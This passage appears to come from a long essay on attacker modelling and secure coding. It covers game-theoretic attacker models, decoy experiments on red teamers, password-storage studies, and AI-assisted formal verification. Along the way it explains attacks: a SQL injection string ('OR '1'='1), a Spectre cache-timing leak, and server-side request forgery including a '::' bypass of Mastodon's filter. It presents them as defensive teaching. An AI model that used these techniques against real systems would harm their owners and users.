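The number λ measures the adversary's precision. At zero he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes closer to perfect rationality. Researchers estimate λ from people's choices.

A plan built for a perfectly rational thief can be dangerous against a slightly careless one. With λ = 1 and the shop's careful plan of p = 0.7, the thief's options are worth 3 and 2.8, so he picks target 1 only 55 percent of the time. The shop's expected loss is 0.55 × 1.2 + 0.45 × 7 = 3.81, which is worse than the 2.86 it could have guaranteed without knowing anything about him. The best plan against this thief is about p = 0.53, which makes target 1 clearly more attractive. He then picks target 2 only 7 percent of the time, and the shop's expected loss falls to about 2.12.

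*Level-k reasoning* instead assumes that people think only a limited number of steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0, and so on. Suppose neither side can observe the other's plan. A level-1 thief expects the analyst to watch each target half the time, so he attacks target 1, where he expects to gain 5 instead of 2. A level-2 shop foresees this, watches target 1 every night and loses nothing. But a level-3 thief foresees that and attacks target 2, and the shop loses 10.

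People may also stop searching as soon as they find something good enough. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) discusses this habit, which economists call "satisficing". An attacker with this habit might take the first password file he finds, even if a better one is in the next folder.

#### Experiments with decoys

The largest experiment here is the Tularosa Study, which Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, analysed. In it, 139 professional red teamers, whose job is to attack networks in order to test them, each spent a day attacking a copy of the same simulated network. The analysis covers 123 of them. The network had 50 real machines. For some participants it also had 50 decoys, which answered scans much as real machines did but which no exploit could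 break into. Some participants were told that there might be deception on the network, whether or not there was. The assignment to the four groups was random. These are the average numbers of successful exploits that participants reported:

| | Not told about deception | Told about deception |
|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 8.4 | 4.8 |
| Decoys | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Participants targeted an average of 22.8 real machines when there were decoys and 32.0 when there were none. Much of this difference can be explained without psychology. Half of the machines were decoys, and 52 percent of the commands that contained a machine's address targeted decoys, about what one would expect from any attacker who could not tell them from real machines.

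The warning's effect is better evidence of how the attackers thought, because the warning reduced reported successes even where there were no decoys. Where there were decoys, warned participants set off a decoy's alarm after 12 minutes on average, and unwarned participants after 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants went looking for the trick, and one admitted to having "wasted a lot of time looking for the deception". The researchers saw signs of sunk-cost thinking in this. They saw confirmation bias in the group that had decoys but no warning, which got nearly three times as many failure messages from one popular exploit as any other group, apparently by retrying it repeatedly. These readings are plausible, but exploits often fail on real machines too, so retrying is not necessarily irrational.

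#### Bait for particular biases

A later project, GAMBiT, set out to trigger attackers' biases. It belongs to ReSCIND, a US intelligence research programme that *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025) describes as an effort to turn attackers' mental weaknesses against them. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 61 skilled participants each spend two days attacking a simulated company. Thirteen of its 38 machines lay on the route to the valuable data, and in two of the three rounds the researchers placed bait along it. They gave some accounts names ending in "-adm" but no administrator's powers, to catch people who judge by appearances. They also left a note with passwords that might work at once and a slower but more reliable method, to catch people who hate to lose time.

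In the main comparison, the 20 participants without bait directed 67.8 percent of their commands at machines on the route, while the 22 with bait directed 49.5 percent. Those with bait also made less progress through the network, though most participants never got past the second of twelve stages. The fake administrator accounts had no clear effect on how often participants tried to use administrator accounts.

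The result shows that bait diverts attackers, but only weakly supports the theory about why. The group without bait took part in November and December 2024 and the group with bait in February and March 2025, so something besides the bait may have changed. Bait also gives any attacker more to look at, whether or not the attacker is biased. A better test would compare bait that targets a bias with the same amount of bait that does not.

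Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues found that deception on individual machines was effective at stopping participants from completing a data theft. *An Exploratory Study of a Masking Strategy of Cyberdeception* found that attackers tended to prefer a sure gain to a risky one. All such findings are about people, and an AI agent attacking the same network might not share their biases.

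### The price of assuming the worst

In the two-server game, the shop that plans for the worst expects to lose 2.86 against every attacker, whether he is greedy, spiteful or careless. It does not need to know the attacker's motives, so a wrong profile cannot mislead it. However, it over-protects the order records against the thief. The analyst watches them five nights in seven when two would be enough, and the shop loses 2.86 when it could have lost 1.14.

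The extra cost is much larger across the whole internet. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, points out that the usual threat model has one defender facing one determined attacker who tries everything. That cannot be the situation of all two billion users, because even if there were two million attackers, users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

Most people take few precautions and come to no harm in a given year. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) explained this by the economics of attacks. An attack on millions of people has to make a profit on average, and most possible attacks do not. Their example is a password based on the name of the user's dog. Suppose, with invented numbers, that finding out a stranger's dog's name costs $2 in labour, one user in 100 has such a password, and a break-in earns $50. The attacker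 then spends an average of $200 to earn $50, so hardly anyone will attack dog's-name passwords this way, even though they are weak.

Attackers also have to find the right victims. Herley considered a sign, such as a person's address or job, and assumed that 90 percent of the people who have it are profitable to attack when one person in 100 is. If only one in 100,000 is, Bayes' theorem reduces that 90 percent to about 0.9 percent (Herley prints 0.09). If one person in 10,000 is profitable to attack and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts, he must find a sign about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among those without.

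Then he has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so a thief with stolen bank passwords needs accomplices to receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each accomplice is useful only once or twice.

All of this depends on what attacks cost, and AI is making many of them cheaper. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argued that language models let attackers tailor attacks to millions of people, when previously they had to choose between a generic attack on millions and a tailored attack on a few. In a test on half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a language model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95 percent of its finds were correct. A conventional tool found about half as many, and just under 70 percent of its finds were correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and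 the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, but model prices have been falling fast. If a model can find a dog's name in public posts for two cents, the attack on dogs' names costs $2 for every $50 it brings in.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that low success rates also matter less when each attempt is cheap. The risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) generally predict more attacks, both from existing attackers and from people who would not have tried before. Florêncio and Herley's reasoning still holds, but a defender who skipped a precaution because of it in 2011 should redo the calculation.

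### Claims that nothing can refute

Over-protection is also hard to detect. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) gives a logical reason. To refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, one would need a system that is secure without it. But nobody can observe that a system is secure, because "secure" means that nothing bad will ever happen. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but years without one don't show that it is secure. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, which doesn't prove that the password was secure or insecure.

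New attacks can therefore add measures to the list, but no observation can remove one. Herley illustrates the result with the advice to use a different strong password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and a random 40-bit password for each has to memorise 4,000 bits, plus 525 to match passwords to accounts, which is as hard as memorising 1,362 digits of pi.

His argument does not affect claims that a defence is sufficient, since one successful attack refutes them. Assumptions about attackers also differ in whether they can be refuted. If a designer assumes that nobody can factor a number of a certain size, somebody may prove her wrong by doing it, as happened twice in September 2026. But the assumption that attackers will try every six-letter password cannot be disproved, however many years pass without such an attack.

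One reply is that security comes in degrees. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) said that one has to ask "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?" Herley had anticipated this reply. If the claim is only that a measure improves security, finding that its users fare no better still does not refute it. The measure may be a backup, like a lifeboat on a ship that has not sunk. Attackers may have found an easier way in. Or the attack may hit so few users, say one in a million each year, that a study would have to follow millions of people to detect any difference.

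Herley's own remedy is to state the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. Another remedy is to set a deadline, because his proof covers only predictions with no time limit. For example, a company can check the claim "Without this measure, thieves will break into at least one account in a thousand this year."

Another reply is that programmers often make a narrower claim, about what an attacker can do to a particular program. Herley called the general statement that a bad outcome "can" occur a tautology, because it means only that whatever a measure does not prevent remains possible. That criticism seems hasty when someone has a working exploit. A tester who says that a certain message will crash an OpenBSD machine can send the message and see whether it does. A crash shows that the program needs some repair if it is to keep running whatever anyone sends it. It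 does not show that one particular check is the only possible repair, or that anyone would have bothered to attack.

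## The case that secure coding needs a model of attackers

Many security experts believe that programmers who don't think about attackers will write insecure code, even if a programmer can fix some bugs, such as OpenBSD's, without doing so. Their reasoning comes down to three premises:

- P1: Code is secure only relative to an adversary.
- P2: Which adversary matters depends on attackers' goals, resources and behaviour.
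- P3: So whoever writes secure code competently must model those goals, resources and behaviour.

### P1: secure against whom?

In the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests, teams write a program and then attack one another's. *Understanding security mistakes developers make* (Votipka, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) examines three of the contest problems, each with its own attacker. In one, teams wrote programs for a bank and its cash machine, and the attacker could read and alter all traffic between them. In another, they wrote a shared database, and the attacker could send it commands but couldn't read anyone else's traffic. Sending passwords unencrypted would have been safe in the database problem, but in the banking problem the attacker could have read them.

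P1 holds even for code that might seem secure against everybody, but it requires very little. A program that checks each price number before using it never reads outside its list, whoever sends the request. "Whoever sends the request" is itself an adversary model, though a minimal one, and it leaves out the thief who measures a smart card's power use. A coder can therefore satisfy P1 by assuming an adversary she knows nothing about.

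### P2: which adversary?

Storing passwords is a good test of P2 because it looks like a purely technical job. If a website keeps passwords in a plain text file, a thief who copies it has them all. The usual remedy is a hash function, which turns a password into a string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the password. The site stores only the string, and when a user logs in, it hashes what she typed and compares the result with the stored string. A thief with the file now has to guess passwords, hash each guess and look for a match. A good scheme also mixes a different random value, called a salt, into each password, so that the thief has to repeat the work for every user.

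How much this helps depends on the thief's resources. Suppose his graphics card computes ten billion simple hashes a second. There are about 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters, so he can try them all in 21 seconds. If the site hashes each password 10,000 times, the same search takes nearly two and a half days. NIST used to recommend at least 1,000 repetitions and by 2017 recommended at least 10,000, according to *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017). Repetition also slows legitimate logins, so a site can't pick an enormous number, and somebody has to estimate how much computing power thieves can afford.

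Developers also need to consider attackers' goals, which are easy to misjudge. Naiakshina and colleagues describe a survey of 150 websites in which Bonneau and Preibusch found better password security on sites that held payment details, and the worst on content sites, which had little reason to care. But attackers may want more than what a site holds. Many people use the same password in several places, so attackers can use a badly protected site to get into well-protected ones, as Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) point out in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*.

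P2 matters less where full protection takes almost no effort. Checking that a price is valid takes a line of code, so developers don't need to ask who would send a bad one. The premise is strongest where protection is a matter of degree and increasing it takes more effort.

### P3: from the code to the coder

P3 doesn't follow from P1 and P2 alone. A bridge's safety depends on the weight of the lorries that cross it, but a welder can follow the drawings without knowing what a lorry weighs. A defender of P3 has to show that secure coding is more like designing the bridge than welding it.

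*The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) is the best-known attempt to make this case. Schneier wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail, and that people who don't think about how things can be made to fail will miss most security problems. In one of his examples, a student collected her car after a service by giving only her last name, and wondered whether anybody who knew the name could have taken the car.

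She needed to know almost nothing about car thieves to wonder this. She only had to imagine someone other than the owner giving the name. Working out how likely the theft was, or whether the dealership's insurance would pay, would take more knowledge, but Schneier regarded that as ordinary expertise and thought the important part was noticing that the theft was possible.

John Kelsey, a former security consultant, wrote in a comment under Shostack's *Think Like An Attacker?* that he often found major problems by asking a system's designer why he couldn't do this or that. The designers often had all the information they needed to find the attacks themselves, but they liked their systems and had spent their time looking for reasons attacks were impossible.

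#### Adversarial thinking

Some teachers ask for a richer model than that. They often define adversarial thinking as "the ability to think like a hacker", but Hamman and Hopkinson (2016), in *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, considered this definition too vague to teach from. Drawing on a psychologist's theory of intelligence, they defined adversarial thinking as the ability to adopt hackers' technical capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning.

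They illustrate this with an intruder, described by Clifford Stoll in 1988, who knew the Unix operating system as well as a professional administrator. He noticed that a text editor's mail feature, which delivered messages by moving files into other users' folders, would also move a file into the system's own folder. He used this to give himself full control of the machine, and he altered the logs to hide his tracks.

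Only the strategic ability is mainly about people, and much of it is guessing what the defenders will do. A programmer trying to find the flaw in the mail feature before the intruder did would have needed the unconventional perspective far more than strategic ability. Anticipating an intruder's next move is part of the job for the network defenders Hamman and Hopkinson had in mind, but rarely for someone writing a text editor.

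#### Fewer assumptions

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, divides the security mindset into two skills. The easier skill, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is to imagine attacks and block them. The harder one is to make a system's security depend on fewer assumptions.

His main example is the password file. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will read it, so he hides it in a special part of the disk, then encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could keep encrypting and hiding keys, but seven hidden keys would not be much safer than two, because a thief who has found a way to read the disk can probably read all of them. Someone with the deeper skill is bothered by having to assume that nobody can read the file, and looks for a design that stays secure even if somebody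 does, which leads to hashing the passwords.

Yudkowsky also quotes a case from CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post on a Princeton University blog. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails sent them from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not control. Somebody registered it and received the replies, along with bounced messages containing things like bank statements. A company could have avoided this by predicting that someone would register the domain. It could also have avoided it without predicting anything, by making it a rule never to let replies go to an address it didn't control.

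This counts against P3. A designer who hashes passwords no longer needs to guess how a thief might reach the file, or whether he is cleverer than she is. But she still has to estimate how fast he can test passwords, and Yudkowsky himself wants a salt in case users choose weak passwords. Yudkowsky also calls adversarial reasoning mandatory, and it is hard to see how designers would know which assumptions to remove without it. Every program rests on thousands of assumptions, and designers worry about whether the password file will stay secret because people steal files.

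He gives no data for his view that the deeper skill is rare and hard to teach. The two may also differ only in degree, as the sceptical character in his dialogue suggests. He offers OpenBSD as a model of the deeper skill and writes that its developers treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. But in 2026 they labelled their fix for the 27-year-old crash bug a reliability fix, which suggests that they are less strict than he says, at least in their labels.

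### Shostack's objection

Adam Shostack has argued for years that "think like an attacker" is bad advice because most engineers can't follow it. In *Think Like An Attacker?* he compares it to asking them to think like a professional chef. Few people know how to plan a restaurant's menu or serve a hundred dinners in an hour, and engineers know just as little about how attackers spend their days.

Shostack himself used the phrase "think like an attacker" when he first joined Microsoft. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake*, he recalls a developer who said he had no idea how an attacker thought, and that if Shostack expected him to read a book about it, Shostack could write the features customers were paying for in the meantime. Shostack also points out that professionals get this wrong. President Obama said that tribal divisions in Libya ran deeper than American analysts had expected,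 even though those analysts had billions of dollars in funding, so a programmer has little hope of predicting what a foreign military hacking unit will do.

Shostack recommends that engineers start from their own design, which they know, and use a method such as STRIDE. *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* also recommends starting from the technology, because the people and events that threaten a system are so varied and unpredictable. In *Adversarial Thinking and Wargames*, Shostack accepts that military academies teach adversarial thinking, but says their students chose a career in conflict and spend years learning to see the world in terms of fights.

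Shostack quotes an example from his Microsoft colleague Larry Osterman that could support either side. Osterman had to tell developers many times that the server must check a value even if the customer's program has already checked it, because the program talking to the server might not be theirs. He took this to show that thinking like a bad guy requires a special mindset. But the developers could have avoided the mistake by learning one fact about trust boundaries, without thinking about a bad guy.

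#### How much of P3 survives

Ryan Russell replied under Shostack's first post that people going into catering *should* learn to think like a chef. He has a point, because P3 may still be true even if most engineers can't model attackers. In that case, most engineers couldn't write secure code on their own. To refute P3, Shostack also has to show that starting from the design works well enough without such a model. His experience at Microsoft supports this, but he doesn't offer a controlled comparison. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* still tells designers to shift their attention from how a product should work to how people might abuse it.

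Shostack also concedes that defenders must pay attention to what real attackers do. He denies only that they have to "walk a mile in their shoes". This grants much of what P2 requires. An engineer can look up how many passwords a thief can test in a second, and whether thieves try stolen passwords on other sites. Looking up these facts is a way of modelling attackers without trying to imagine being one.

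### What goes wrong when developers write insecure code

Coders might write insecure code because they aren't paying attention to security, don't know enough about it, or misjudge the attacker. Experiments with human developers help to distinguish these causes.

#### Password storage, with and without a prompt

In a 2017 study, Naiakshina and colleagues gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn a whole working day to write the registration code for a social network. They asked half of the students to store the passwords securely and told the other half that the study was about Java frameworks. Nobody in the second group stored the passwords securely, although nine of the ten understood at least the basics of hashing and six could explain salting. Several said the task hadn't asked for it. In an earlier trial run, some students went back and added secure storage after a questionnaire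 about passwords reminded them.

The students knew that no real passwords were at stake, so in 2019 Naiakshina and colleagues posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers, for €100 or €200 each, to write similar code for a sports photo-sharing site. They left one freelancer out of the statistics because he had guessed the job was a study. They scored the code out of 7, with 6 meaning it followed industry best practice. The table's results for the freelancers are for the first version each one submitted.

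| | Asked for secure storage | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students who hashed the passwords at all | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Students who scored 6 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Freelancers who hashed the passwords at all | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| Freelancers who scored 6 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 21 |

A request for secure storage made a large difference, even though it didn't describe an attacker. Many coders seem to have needed only a reminder that security was part of the job. Some regarded it as an extra, and one freelancer asked for another €20 to add it. At €100, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted the job when the offer mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't.

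But attention was not enough. Most of the freelancers the researchers had asked for secure storage still fell short of best practice. Some used MD5, an old hash function that is much too fast to protect passwords. Eight, including some who added security only after a reminder, used Base64, which rewrites data in a different set of characters and can be reversed by anyone. One of the eight explained that "the clear password is not visible". Others encrypted the passwords, almost all with a key that contained the website's name.

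These mistakes are the best support for P3 in the two studies. Base64 would stop someone who glances at the database and doesn't recognise the encoding, so the coders may well have had an attacker in mind, but a weak one. A thief who has copied the database can work on it for as long as he likes. Even so, a coder who knew only the rule to use bcrypt, a deliberately slow hash function, would have made none of these mistakes. Coders also may not realise they need help. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) found that developers who stored passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice.

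#### Mistakes and misunderstandings

The contestants in Build It, Break It, Fix It had good reason to think about security. They had just under two weeks to build a program before rivals received the source code and tried to break it. They averaged 8.9 years of software development experience, and many had just finished 24 weeks of security courses, according to *Build It, Break It, Fix It Contests* (2020).

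Votipka and colleagues examined 94 of the programs and found 182 vulnerabilities. Only 21 percent of the programs had a vulnerability that came from a simple mistake. One team's banking program checked each message against a list of earlier ones to stop an attacker from resending an old message, but it never added anything to the list. Far more of the programs, 78 percent, had a vulnerability that came from misunderstanding what security required. One team protected each entry in a log against alteration but not the log as a whole, so an attacker could delete or reorder entries.

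Simple mistakes were also easier to find. Rival teams exploited all but one of them, compared with 71 percent of the flaws that came from misunderstanding.

Sixteen of the 52 teams that wrote a log program didn't protect the log against alteration at all, although the problem assumed an attacker who could modify it. This matters for P3 because these teams had a model of the attacker and still failed to work out what it meant for their program. Votipka and colleagues attribute this to a lack of knowledge. Coders readily see that encryption keeps data private, but it is less obvious that an attacker may be able to alter encrypted data without reading it. The teams may instead have never really imagined what somebody with access to the log would do. The contest results don't show which explanation is right.

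Other flaws came from overlooking what an attacker can observe. Eleven of the 27 banking programs leaked information through side channels, such as the size of encrypted messages. If the bank's refusals are a different length from its approvals, an attacker can request withdrawals of various amounts, see which ones succeed and narrow down the balance. About 20 requests are enough for any balance up to a million dollars. To prevent this, a coder has to consider what an attacker can see, but doesn't have to know why he wants the balance.

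Practice at building and skill at attack seem to go together. Parker, Hicks and colleagues (2020), in *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, found that teams that had done well at building were significantly better at finding security bugs in other teams' programs. Good programmers may simply do well at both.

All of this evidence about P3 is indirect, because none of these experiments varied only what the coders knew about attackers. A direct test would ask every coder to write secure password storage and tell only half of them that a thief may copy the whole database and test billions of guesses a second.

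### Who needs the model?

The strictest reading of P3 is that every coder needs a model of attackers. One of the Bonn students is a counterexample. He couldn't explain hashing or salting, but he used his framework's password encoder and scored 6 out of 7, as high as anyone in the study. His registration code didn't work, but two other students got the same score with working code that used the same encoder. The strict reading is more plausible when the coder has to decide something that no library can, such as which nurses may see which records.

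It might be enough for someone on the team to have a model of attackers. Several students assumed that in a real company a supervisor or a security expert would take care of it. Dividing the work has some merit. Emmett Shear, a programmer who had founded a company and was also in charge of its security, commented under Schneier's essay that he couldn't build things and look for ways to break them on the same day. But everybody may expect somebody else to do it. Many of the freelancers said that the client should have asked for security, but a client who doesn't know about hashing won't ask. An outside expert may not know the code well enough to find its weak points, which is one reason Microsoft gave the job to its developers. Kelsey avoided both problems by putting hostile questions to the designer, who answered them.

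On the weakest reading, somebody needed a model of attackers to create the rules or tools that coders now use. This reading fits password storage best. The student's encoder applied bcrypt and a random salt automatically, because other people had worked out what a thief with the file could do. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a sequel to Yudkowsky's dialogue, the security expert allows that a smart ordinary paranoid might secure a very simple internet system by looking up the usual defences and using software that others have checked. A very novel system is much harder to secure, because its designers have to invent their own best practices.

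Rules also go out of date. One freelancer still believed that MD5 made passwords "almost impossible to compromise". None of the students used a memory-hard hash function, which is expensive to attack because it requires a lot of fast memory, even though one of the two frameworks included one. Bcrypt has a setting for how much work each hash takes. Its inventors proposed 64 (2^6) rounds for ordinary users' passwords, and by 2017 researchers commonly used 4,096 (2^12). Somebody had to track how much computing power thieves could buy in order to raise that number, but a coder who uses up-to-date settings doesn't have to.

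## How far rules, safe languages and proofs replace a model of attackers

If a password library can spare a coder from thinking about thieves, perhaps better tools can spare her from thinking about attackers at all. P3 would then be true only in its weakest reading, that somebody needed a model of attackers to build the tools. In *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, a company that works on mathematical proofs about software, argues that AI can make such proofs cheap, and that security may then no longer depend on racing to patch the next vulnerability. Two older and cheaper tools already prevent whole classes of attack.

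### Queries an attacker cannot rewrite

Suppose a customer at the shop's checkout types a discount code, and the program looks it up by pasting the code between quotation marks in a database command:

`SELECT * FROM discounts WHERE code = '...'`

A thief who knows no code types `' OR '1'='1` instead. His first quotation mark ends the code, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM discounts WHERE code = '' OR '1'='1'`

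Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every discount. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language of the command. A *parameterised query* prevents it by sending the command and the data separately:

1. The program sends the database `SELECT * FROM discounts WHERE code = ?`.
2. The database works out the structure of the command, in which the question mark can only stand for a value.
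3. The program sends whatever the customer typed.
4. The database looks for a discount whose code is exactly those characters. For the thief's text it finds none.

The database interprets the command before it receives what the customer types, so nothing the customer types can change the command. A coder who always writes queries this way is safe from the attack even if she has never heard of it.

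The method works only for values, though. If users can choose which column to search, the program has to put the column's name into the command itself. Anthropic's dashboard of vulnerabilities that its models have found (Anthropic, 2026) includes an injection through an unquoted column name in DHIS2, a system for managing health data. The usual remedy is to accept only names from a fixed list.

### Languages that check every write

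When a C program writes past the end of an array, it overwrites whatever follows in memory, which may include data that controls what the processor does next. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw of this kind in FreeBSD, another free operating system. Its file-sharing code copied part of an incoming message into an area with 96 bytes of room. The code checked the length against a limit of 400 bytes, so an attacker could overwrite up to 304 bytes beyond the end.

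In a memory-safe language such as Java or Rust, every array stores its length. The language checks each position against that length before writing, unless the position can be proved valid in advance. The 97th byte would have stopped the program or caused an error that the program could handle. The programmers would not have had to supply a limit, so they could not have used the wrong one. An attacker who only wants to crash the program may still succeed. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested code from 32 AI models in five languages. For most models, C had the highest rate of vulnerabilities.

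Memory-safe languages usually let programmers switch the protection off, and some programs need this. A virtual machine monitor, which runs several customers' systems on one physical computer and keeps them apart, has to handle raw memory addresses to deal with the hardware directly. In Rust, programmers mark such code with the word "unsafe". The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in an unsafe operation in a monitor that Carlini and colleagues did not name. A malicious customer could use the flaw to write outside the proper area in the monitor's own memory. It would be easy to crash the monitor this way, but the AI model did not manage to build an exploit that did more.

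AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), a security bulletin from the same day, describes a similar flaw, possibly the same one, that Anthropic had reported in Firecracker, a monitor written in Rust. Someone with full control of a virtual machine could cause an out-of-bounds write by changing the settings of a data queue after the device that used it had started. Memory safety is still useful despite these flaws, since reviewers can at least look where code is marked "unsafe".

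### Proofs that cover every input

A test checks one input at a time, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Suppose a program copies a message into an area with 100 slots, numbered 0 to 99. It sets a counter to 0. While the counter is below 100 and bytes remain, it writes the next byte to the slot with the counter's number and adds 1 to the counter. The counter is never negative, because it starts at 0 and only grows. It is below 100 at every write, because the program has just checked. Every write therefore lands in one of the 100 slots, whatever the message's content or length.

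A proof about a real program works much the same way, but it needs an exact description of the machine and an exact statement of the property. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes proofs one of the best uses of language models, because if a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

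Before AI, proving most software correct took too much work to be practical. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware), took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by running it on many generated inputs. The two companies turned 239 of these tests into statements to prove. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property to be proved, which is that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally,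 without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all.

The work also revealed bugs that years of testing had missed. OpenNET (2026), a Russian technology news site, reports that Claude found hundreds of them and prepared fixes.

A second project allows a closer comparison with seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude to help prove properties of xv6, a teaching kernel from MIT, in 102 days. Even if both worked on it every day, that is less than seven person-months. The table's figures for the libraries include the total length of the proofs from Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

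| Project | Code | Lines of proof | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 | The kernel does exactly what its specification says |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million | The kernel never breaks its own internal rules, and certain commands produce only permitted output |
| 123 libraries | 239 test programs | 180 million | The programs exit without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 MB |

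The result for the libraries is the weakest of the three, although it covers far more software. A library can return a wrong answer, exit normally and still satisfy what was proved, and the proofs don't cover code that the 239 tests never reach. They also apply to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors, while most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. That limit may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published eight days later, announced a proof that covers everything a Linux process does when it runs one particular x86 program.

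### What a proof leaves out

The bugs in the CompCert compiler lay outside its proof, and newer projects have had similar problems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official RISC-V description that their own proof relied on. The blogger at kirancodes.me tested a verified version of the compression library zlib, written in Lean, and found a buffer overflow in Lean's supporting code, which the proof did not cover. Symbolic Software (2026) reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries the company Cryspen had promoted as verified. The two were in a bitter public dispute about it, so Symbolic Software's account is hardly neutral. But Keles (2026), who is very optimistic about formal verification, also warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

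#### Spectre

Spectre, an attack published in January 2018, is harder to blame on somebody's mistake. It can get past a correct bounds check, such as the one that keeps the shop's program inside its list of 100 prices. A processor often has to wait for data before it can determine whether a number is below 100. To save time, it predicts the result and carries on.

The attacker sends valid numbers until the processor regularly guesses "yes", and then sends a number far beyond the list. The processor reads whatever is stored there, perhaps part of a password. If the program next uses that value to look up an entry in a second table, the processor does that too. When the guess turns out to be wrong, the processor discards the results, but the entry it looked up is still in the cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker who can measure which entry now loads fastest can work out the secret value.

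Most proofs rely on a machine model in which discarded work leaves no trace, so the program never reads outside the list. Those proofs remained valid after Spectre, but they did not cover timing, and programs leaked secrets anyway. Somebody had to add timing to what an attacker can observe, much as Lowe had to let Charlie take part in a protocol under his own name. Compilers can now insert an instruction that makes the processor wait for the comparison, or force the number into range so that the read stays inside the list even when the processor guesses wrong.

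### Local defects and policy defects

The FreeBSD flaw is a *local defect*, one that a reader can see and fix in the code itself. The area has room for 96 bytes and the code lets in more, which is wrong whatever the program is for. A *policy defect* breaks a rule that the code doesn't state. The payslip service from the first example might fetch documents with

`SELECT * FROM payslips WHERE number = ?`

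A payslip lookup can use a parameterised query, run in a memory-safe language and be proved never to crash, yet still show any employee a colleague's payslip. The code isn't wrong until someone specifies that employees may see only their own payslips.

#### The link preview

Some policy defects are hard to notice even for someone who knows the business well. Suppose a company adds link previews to its public chat service. When a user pastes a web address, the company's server fetches the page and shows its title and a picture. The specification requires the server to fetch the address the user supplies, and the code meets this requirement.

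An outsider then pastes the address of the company's payroll server. He can't reach that server from the internet, but the preview server can reach it from inside the company's network. The payroll server trusts requests from inside, so it responds, and the preview shows the outsider part of the response. This attack is called *server-side request forgery*. On many cloud services, a request to one internal address can also return the credentials that the preview server uses to reach the company's other systems.

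Programming languages have no rule for which destinations a server should refuse. A programmer has to know that machines inside the network trust the preview server and that an outsider would want to exploit that. She can then write a rule that refuses internal addresses, but it is easy to get wrong. Mastodon, a social network program that also shows link previews, had such a rule, and Anthropic's dashboard lists a way around it. The attacker gives the address as `::`, which in the newer form of internet addresses means "no particular address" but on many systems leads back to the machine itself. An attacker can also supply a harmless-looking website that redirects the server to an internal address, so the program has to repeat the check after every redirect.

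A more reliable solution is to run the preview service on a separate machine that can't reach the company's network. This doesn't depend on a complete list of bad addresses, so it is an example of what Yudkowsky called the deeper skill. But the company may want previews of its own internal pages in chats between employees. Then it has to decide who may see which preview, and moving the service won't solve that problem.

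### Does the attacker just move into the specification?

One reply to Galois is that these methods only move the model of the attacker from the code into the specification. This is right for policy defects. To prove the preview service secure, someone would first have to write down which destinations are off limits, which requires the same knowledge of outsiders as before.

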